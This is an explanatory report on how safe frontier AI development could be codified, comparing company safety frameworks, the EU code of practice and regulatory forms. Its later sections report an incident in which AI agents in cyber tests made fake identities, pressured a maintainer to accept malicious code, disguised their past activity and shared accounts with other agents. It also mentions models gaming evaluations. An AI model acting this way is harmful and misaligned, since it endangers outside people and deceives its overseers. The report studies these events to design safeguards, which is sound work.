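# A codified method for developing advanced AI safely: what it would need to contain and who could set it

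## What would it mean to codify safe AI development?

A codified method for developing AI safely would be a written, agreed set of steps, limits and proofs that a developer could follow and an outsider could check. It would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Some other hazardous fields already have similar methods. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the federal manual for American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The manual sorts biological agents into biosafety levels and prescribes containment measures for each level, including where to put handwashing sinks.

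Parts of a method for developing frontier AI safely exist in company policies, an EU code of practice, a few laws and some general standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

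### How developers make a frontier model, and what could go wrong

Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen data, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, alternating this with testing until the results satisfy them. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The company may use the system internally, which is called internal deployment, and may release it to customers or the public. After release, it monitors the system's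 performance and updates it. Bengio and colleagues note that the stages overlap and that different firms sometimes carry out different ones. A rule about what a developer must do "before release" therefore concerns a product that may already be in use inside the company and will probably change after release.

AI can do many kinds of harm, including biased hiring and fraud, but the debate about frontier AI centres on three severe ones. First, a model might help people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Second, a model might help attackers break into computer networks. AI companies have already reported state-linked groups using their tools in cyber operations. The third harm is loss of control, in which AI agents copy themselves, acquire resources and escape human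 oversight. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues counted this among the more speculative risks, but observed that companies and governments increasingly took it seriously.

### From principle to law

Written guidance comes in several forms, which differ in who issues them and whom they bind. A principle states an aim. A company policy is a firm's promise about its own conduct. The main example in this field is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. A code of practice recommends practices or procedures, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian national standards institute, HZN. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, defines a standard more narrowly than everyday speech does. It uses the definition from ISO and IEC, the two big international standards bodies, of a document "established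 by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for repeated use.

Legislatures pass laws, and executive agencies issue regulations, which are also binding. The European Union, however, calls some of its laws "Regulations", including the AI Act.

Take one requirement: test the model for dangerous cyber ability before release. Schuett and colleagues show how a testing requirement can harden by degrees. At its most abstract, companies must use "adequate methods" for testing their systems. A firmer version names the kinds of ability to test, brings in independent third parties and makes the results count in the decision to release. The most specific version prescribes a detailed testing regime. With invented wording, the cyber requirement might run through the six forms like this:

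| Form | Who issues it | The cyber requirement | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Anyone | Developers should understand what attacks a model makes possible before they release it. | Whether to test at all, and what result is too dangerous |
| Company policy | The developer | We will test each major model and add safeguards if it reaches our threshold. | Whether rivals do the same, and whether the company will keep the threshold |
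| Code of practice | A public body or group of experts | Developers should run recognised cyber tests, involve outside testers and weigh the results before release. | Which tests count, and how hard the testers must try |
| Standard | A standards body | Give the model its usual tools, run it on graded attack exercises, and record settings, attempts and success rate. | What success rate should block release, and whether anyone has to comply |
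| Regulation | An agency | File the results, obtained under the named standard, 30 days before release. | Whether the tests reveal what the model can really do |
| Law | A legislature | No one may release a frontier model without assessing and reducing the risk of serious cyberattack. | The method and the limit, which pass to agencies and courts |

In this series, the law binds everyone but settles almost nothing about the test, which is described in a voluntary standard. Legislators normally leave detail to agencies, which often leave it to standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi explain that voluntary text can become a legal duty if a law refers to the standard. The EU takes a softer approach, in which the authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard has met the corresponding legal requirement.

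Even so, a standard may not be detailed enough. From 50 interviews with people who write, use or compete with AI standards, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that advanced AI needs more detailed technical specifications beneath the standards. Their case study was bias in language models, so the finding applies to cyber testing only by analogy, though the analogy seems good. A tester has to draw out what a model can do by giving it tools, rephrasing the task, adding software that helps it plan, or training it a little further. Specialists call this elicitation. Testers who differ in effort and skill can follow the same written standard and report very different abilities, and the best approach varies from one model to the next.

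### Prescriptive rules and goals

Besides choosing a code's form, its writers must choose whether to specify actions or results. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based rule would require that people be prevented from falling off. Under the goal-based rule, whoever is responsible could choose how to prevent falls, provided they could justify their choice.

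Penny and Eaton worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which was then drafting goal-based rules for air traffic software. They and their co-authors objected that under prescriptive rules, a firm that installs a required safety rail has done its legal duty, so if someone still falls, whoever wrote the rule is blamed. They also argued that because prescriptive rules are based on past experience, they go out of date in a field that changes quickly and may stop firms from adopting better practice.

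Goal-based rules also have drawbacks. Schuett and colleagues list less legal certainty, more expensive enforcement, and a harder job for inspectors, who must judge whether conduct is consistent with an aim instead of checking for a specific feature such as a guardrail. Penny and colleagues report that contractors working under goal-based British defence standards often had trouble producing a reasonable safety argument or convincing evidence, partly because safety staff joined after the design was finished.

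The choice can differ between requirements and change over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules but began moving towards principles in the 1990s, having found the rules burdensome and insufficient to prevent major accidents. Schuett and colleagues expected frontier AI regulation to move the other way, from principles towards rules, as knowledge accumulates. They thought that reporting requirements for developers could already be quite specific, that security requirements should be moderately specific, and that testing requirements should stay abstract for now.

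That last recommendation is in some tension with their own reasoning. They hold that a regulator should prefer specific rules when firms' interests diverge from the public's, and they assume that AI developers' interests do diverge. They resolve this by pairing loose principles with close oversight from regulators and third parties. Without that oversight, the case for loose principles is much weaker.

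### Rules about process and rules about the product

Goal-based and prescriptive rules can each apply to how an organisation works or to how its product behaves, so the cyber requirement could take four forms. A regulator could prescribe a process, such as having two outside teams each spend 200 hours attacking the model, or set a goal for the process by requiring the developer to run an effective programme for finding dangerous cyber abilities. For the product, the regulator could prescribe a score, such as the model failing all forty attack exercises on a list, or require the developer to show that the released system gives attackers no serious help.

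In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based regulation, which sets goals for the process firms follow. Firms must analyse their own risks, plan how to control them and keep people in charge throughout. Food safety rules in many countries already require processors to identify hazards in their own plants and plan controls. Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because its designs, uses and failures vary so much and change so fast. Their examples include self-driving cars, social media and hiring software, and their case is persuasive for AI as a whole. It is weaker for frontier AI, where there are few developers and a short list of severe harms, so a common test is easier to imagine. Still, they doubt that performance tests suited to a car's brakes, which have one job, will work well for a general-purpose model with countless uses.

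Under process rules, effort can be mistaken for safety. A developer could hold every meeting, fill in every form and still release a dangerous model. Penny and colleagues wanted firms to give evidence of how the system behaves instead of documenting how hard they had tried. Compliance with a good process would still count as evidence, but it would usually need support from testing, analysis or experience in the field. They also wanted proof that the evidence came from a known version of the software, the one going into service. This matters for frontier AI because a company may test one version of a model, train it further, and release another.

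Product rules have a weakness too, because firms can design products just to pass the test. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers made diesel cars run cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. A frontier model may game a test without anyone arranging it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which gives outsiders more reason to ask about process.

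### The five stages of risk management

Much of the existing guidance on process descends from ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the work into five stages. Here they are with the cyber example:

1. Risk planning fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. The developer describes who will use the model and with what tools, foreseeable misuse included, and decides in advance how much added risk of a serious attack it would accept.
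2. Risk identification looks for sources of risk, the events that could follow, their consequences and the controls already in place. One source might be an ability to find unknown software flaws, and one event a criminal using it against a hospital.
3. Risk analysis gathers information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Tests of the model's cyber ability belong here.
4. Risk evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria from the first stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
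5. Risk mitigation reduces the risk until it is, for example by filtering training data, blocking certain requests or limiting access.

The name of the fourth stage, risk evaluation, can be confusing because AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In this scheme, those tests supply evidence for the third stage. A developer can run dozens of them without performing a risk evaluation if nobody has decided what result would be unacceptable.

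A bigger disagreement is over the meaning of "risk". ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives, so a company could properly list a rival's earlier launch as a risk alongside a cyberattack on strangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a company that insures itself against lawsuits has reduced a risk, even though it has made no one else safer. Ziosi and colleagues therefore borrow their structure from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 on content, and they don't count transferring risk as mitigation. That seems the right choice for harms that fall mostly on outsiders, but it does not supply a ready-made method, since most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier AI and address systems built for narrow tasks.

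### What "agreed method" demands

A codified method must first be specific enough for a developer to follow. "Use adequate methods" is too vague, because two honest companies could read it and do quite different things. But the method need not prescribe every step. Decker (2018) writes in *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a research paper for the British government, that pure systems of goals or of rules are rare in practice. One common mixture is a goal with non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours", courses of action that the regulator agrees in advance to accept. Developers can follow a safe harbour if they are cautious, or argue for a different approach if they think it is better.

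Results also have to be checkable. According to a note in HZN's glossary, a technical specification should indicate, where appropriate, how to determine whether a product, process or service meets the requirements. For the cyber requirement, the specification would state what result counts as failure, which version of the model the result applies to, and what an outsider may see. Where the rule sets only a goal, the developer would have to supply a documented argument supported by evidence, which engineers call a safety case.

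Last, someone must be entitled to set the method. An early edition of ISO's guide defining these terms (1976) recognised two bases for that entitlement. A regulation comes from an authority "legally vested with the necessary power", and a standard from the cooperation and consensus, or general approval, of the interested parties. A company's policy has neither basis, however good its contents. Those entitled to set the method may also lack the expertise to write it. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues judged that AI companies had most of the expertise needed to write detailed rules, and that regulators, who could make such rules binding, did not yet know enough to write them.

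## What do existing frameworks and codes tell a developer to do?

In October 2023, just before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early list of nine kinds of practice, such as testing models, securing them against theft and auditing their training data. Companies did not have to follow it. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a narrower but firmer promise. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, publish its plan for staying below them, and not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk that low. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates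 AI models.

### The if-then rule

In most of the frameworks, the company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will add certain safeguards before going further, and will stop if it can't add them.

A company starts with a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe, and works out which abilities the system would need. Those abilities become the capability threshold. The company then tests the model, ideally making a thorough effort to bring out its full abilities. If the model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). It also adds deployment safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests. Someone then decides whether to proceed.

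Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want both halves of the promise to be measurable. A test score above a certain level would trigger a requirement that a safeguard reach its own measured level of effectiveness, and the company would pause if the safeguard fell short. Real frameworks are usually vaguer. METR found nine elements that recur in them:

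| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A policy on updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

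These counts show only that a document covers the subject. For example, the framework from Elon Musk's company xAI counts as having thresholds, but it says xAI "may utilize" them.

Companies with a threshold for the same danger also use different baselines, so the same test results could exceed one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind compared expected harm with what would be expected in a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model that matched a rival's might never reach Meta's threshold.

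### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical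 cyber capabilities* (2026).

The doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, though other work on the model continued. It also restricted network access and set up automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning whenever Astra worked as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Three days later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the company had released it.

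The framework had some effect. OpenAI disclosed an awkward finding about an unreleased product and delayed part of its own work. But reaching Critical does not bar a release. It requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient, which took less than a month.

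OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that this version strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards hardly mention how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. The Astra case supports this objection, since nobody outside OpenAI could have used the text to predict whether the company would release the model. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the same version also stopped treating mass manipulation by AI as a critical risk.

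Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had since started rewriting its safety rules again and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

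### What Anthropic withdrew and what it added

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In early versions, it tied each threshold to a set of required controls called an "AI Safety Level" and committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

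Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on AI that can automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their weights to roughly level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves, and adopt internal controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse comprehensive logs of critical development work, assess its models' alignment, and publish the findings. It writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

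The policy still obliges Anthropic to delay a model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Applying either condition requires knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

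In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first disliked the revision but then warmed to it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, partly because earlier versions had an escape clause in case competitors did not match its protections. They add that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. These points are a fair defence of the revision's honesty, but they also mean that outsiders had been relying on a promise that was weaker than it looked.

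A company meets the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". On 10 November it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based that judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

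METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside check, had come close to the same conclusion. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Even evaluators with extensive private data could not settle the question, and readers of the public report had much less information.

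Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company's plan for the automated-research threshold does not call for such a pause. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause, and to resume, in cases it does not cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that he hoped "to formalize over time".

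### Google DeepMind, and the separate legal documents

The latest revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), mostly tightened the company's rules. It keeps the "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomed an additional type of capability level and a higher security standard for misuse risks, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The analysis found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

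Some companies now keep a second document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code, and Anthropic has a similar framework. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Keeping the documents separate could matter because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

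### The EU's ten commitments

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, comes closer to a full procedure than any company framework. A developer that signs it must:

1. Write a safety and security framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
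2. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also search for others.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, mapping how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria chosen in advance and a safety margin, and proceed only if they are.
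5. Apply safety measures throughout the model's life.
6. Secure the model against theft, having first stated which attackers the security should stop.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with the evidence and the reasons for going ahead.
8. Assign responsibility for the risks within the company, with the staff and money to manage them.
9. Track serious incidents and report them, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within as many as fifteen for some other harms.
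10. Keep records, and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

The code's first five commitments follow nearly the same order as the five stages of risk management that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The code also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped. It normally requires independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

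The fourth commitment governs whether a model goes ahead, and it is where the code gives the developer the most discretion. According to the wording quoted in METR's comparison, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must justify these tiers, but the code doesn't limit how much risk a tier may allow, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

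### How the frameworks compare with ordinary risk management

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

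These scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The scoring criteria also came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0, which would presumably score lower for the missing pause and higher for the Risk Reports.

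Under risk standards, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept and searches widely for hazards before it measures anything. Most company frameworks instead start with a short list of hazards and a threshold for each. METR's nine common elements include neither a stated risk tolerance nor a search for unfamiliar dangers. In the SaferAI study, most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

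The frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk in terms of harm. Capability is easier to test than risk, but the same capability is more dangerous in a model that millions of people can use without filters than in one that a few researchers use under supervision. Stelling and colleagues argue that even a company that never states its risk tolerance has one, implied by the safeguards it accepts, but outsiders have trouble examining it.

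### The case for loose wording

Anthropic's framework has become less specific over time, although Schuett and colleagues expected AI rules to become more specific as knowledge accumulated. In 2024 Anthropic removed a sixfold safety buffer in its testing and a requirement to use 1% of computing power on elicitation. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, calling such lists "overly rigid".

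Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

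Anthropic also holds that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful will set the pace. Williams and Freund, setting out the company's reasoning, explain that a strict rule can also backfire. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has a motive to decide that it has not crossed it.

Critics reply that loose wording makes the documents nearly useless for holding anyone to account. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for important steps such as pausing development. They also warn that if companies judge their risk relative to competitors, all of them could lower their standards together.

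Anthropic's argument that the science is immature is a convincing reason why a company might decline to fix a test score years ahead. But many frameworks are also vague about who makes the decision and who checks it, and specifying that requires no new science. The SaferAI scores fit this distinction. Combining the best practices would yield only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where methods are still developing, but 75% on governance, where other industries offer precedents. The median company scored 20% on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

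### What the developer still decides

Even a company that followed its framework and the EU code to the letter would have to settle several questions for itself:

- **Whether a model has reached a threshold.** At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews compliance with the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.
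- **How hard to test.** Anthropic's 2024 revision told testers to match the effort expected of real adversaries, which leaves them to guess what those adversaries would do.
- **How well a safeguard must work.** OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.
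- **How much a rival's conduct should count.** OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- **What outsiders may see.** Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, and its own officers, board or trust judge whether the redactions are significant. That duty attaches to a particular model. Anthropic's November finding rested on its expectations of future models, so the policy leaves unclear whether the duty has yet begun.

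## What would the method have to specify at each stage of development?

Many of the requirements in company frameworks take effect at release, when agents built on the model may already have been working inside the company for weeks. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks were now emerging "earlier, during AI development itself". AISI set out the practices it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with companies so that they could later inform formal standards, but it did not seek to make them compulsory.

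### The rule that was missing in July

AISI had seen such a risk in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it tested seven models over 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent must complete a task such as finding protected data. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

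On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

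That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents reused them. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. It could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent the agent believed the situation was a fictional test.

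OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed their own incidents, including the one involving Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes models that broke free of their constraints during hacking tests. No agent broke out at AISI, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people. It explained that with earlier models that had alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". It had also judged open internet access acceptable for those models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The failure to revisit it seems more important than the missing instruction, because nobody will foresee every bad action an agent might take, but an organisation can require its staff to reconsider old permissions whenever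 a stronger model arrives.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Live monitoring would flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Test designers would assume that a capable model might go beyond its assigned task, limit in advance what it could reach, and check that the test could be solved in the intended way. AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing.

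Other governments soon wrote similar rules. In October the American agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends limiting agents' network access to an approved list of addresses where possible, and telling agents clearly what their task includes and excludes. Australian guidance on the same subject, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. Fifteen weeks from incident to foreign guidance is quick, but all of this guidance came after a failure, and learning that way is tolerable only while the failures are small.

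### A contents list

The entry for each stage must state what triggers it, what the developer must do, what evidence to keep, who is responsible, and what the deadline is. In July, AISI had security monitoring and a team to act on it, but nothing that triggered a review of internet access. The table below gives all five parts for ten stages, with invented wording and deadlines.

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Evidence | Who, and by when |
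|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A planned training run exceeds a computing limit, or a smaller model matches a covered one on set tests | Register the model and every version made from it | Computing estimate, test scores | Head of research, before training |
| Hazard identification | A new model, tool or kind of access | Work out how harm could occur and write a requirement against each cause | Analysis linking each requirement to a check | Safety lead, before the change takes effect |
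| Training data and runs | A new dataset, reward or training method | Record sources, filter dangerous material, look for tampering | Dataset record, filter error rates, log of changes | Training lead, before use |
| Testing during training | A set amount of added computing, or a jump on a quick test | Test the current version for dangerous abilities | Version, settings, full transcripts | Evaluation lead, within three days |
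| Internal deployment | First use by staff or as an agent | Limit permissions and connect a tested monitor | Permission list, monitor's test results | Head of security, before first use |
| Security of weights and test environments | The first saved copy of the weights | Restrict copying and outside connections | Access logs, results of mock thefts | Head of security, with a mock theft each quarter |
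| Release | A proposal to give outsiders access or publish the weights | Test the final version, and for published weights test it without safeguards | Safety case for that version | Chief executive, 30 days ahead, or 90 for weights |
| Monitoring afterwards | First outside use | Look for misuse and retest after significant updates | Misuse figures, retest results | Product safety lead, monthly |
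| Incident reporting | An unauthorised action, a theft or a near miss | Preserve records, warn those affected, notify the authority | Timeline, logs, analysis of causes | Duty officer, within 72 hours |
| Stopping and restarting | A failed safeguard or an agent out of control | Suspend the activity and test the fix before resuming | Proof that the same failure no longer occurs | Duty officer stops it at once, and someone else approves the restart |

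### Which models the method covers

Laws usually define the models they cover by the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places a general-purpose model in the strictest category if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer shows that it doesn't belong there. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. Engineers can already use this measure, because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran.

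Training compute alone is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous a model is, though. AISI found that giving agents more compute while they work changes their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A model below the training-compute threshold can therefore become more dangerous without further training, so the table also includes a trigger based on test results.

Legislation also differs on who bears the duties. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers. An earlier, failed California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers and auditors. The July incident suggests that organisations testing models need some of the same duties, since AISI built none of the models involved.

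### Finding hazards before they happen

Safety engineers have systematic methods for finding the unfamiliar dangers that most company frameworks neglect. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for complex systems that depend heavily on software. It treats accidents as failures of control, which may occur even when every part works as designed. That suits AI agents such as the one in AISI's test, where some of the prompts were faulty but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the right instructions.

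With the benefit of hindsight, an analysis of that test might go as follows:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent. Here the main one is harm to people or systems outside the test. Another is a test result that misrepresents the model's ability.
2. **Hazards.** They identify conditions that could lead to those losses, such as an agent being able to act on outside systems when nobody can stop it in time.
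3. **Control structure.** They draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The testing team gives the agent a task and permissions. The agent sends commands to the simulated network and to the internet. Logs and alarms go back to the team, which can end the run. The drawing would have shown a gap, because AISI had no monitor built to follow the agent's actions during the test.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it could do harm if someone gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or ended it too soon or too late.
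5. **Requirements.** They look for the causes of each unsafe action and write a rule to prevent it.

The last two steps might produce these entries:

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Grant internet access | The team grants it to an agent able to attack real sites | Agents can reach only approved addresses |
| End the run | Nobody does, because nobody knows what the agent is doing | A live monitor suspends the run when an agent tries any other address |
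| End the run | The team does so after the agent has sent out malicious code | A gateway holds outgoing code and messages for checking |
| Hold back new runs | The team lifts the hold while an earlier agent's accounts still exist | No run starts until staff have removed what earlier agents left outside |

STPA also involves examining what each controller believed about the system. AISI's staff relied on a judgement about earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. These mistaken beliefs suggest that the method should also require permissions to be renewed for every new model, and someone to solve the task by the intended route before an agent tries it.

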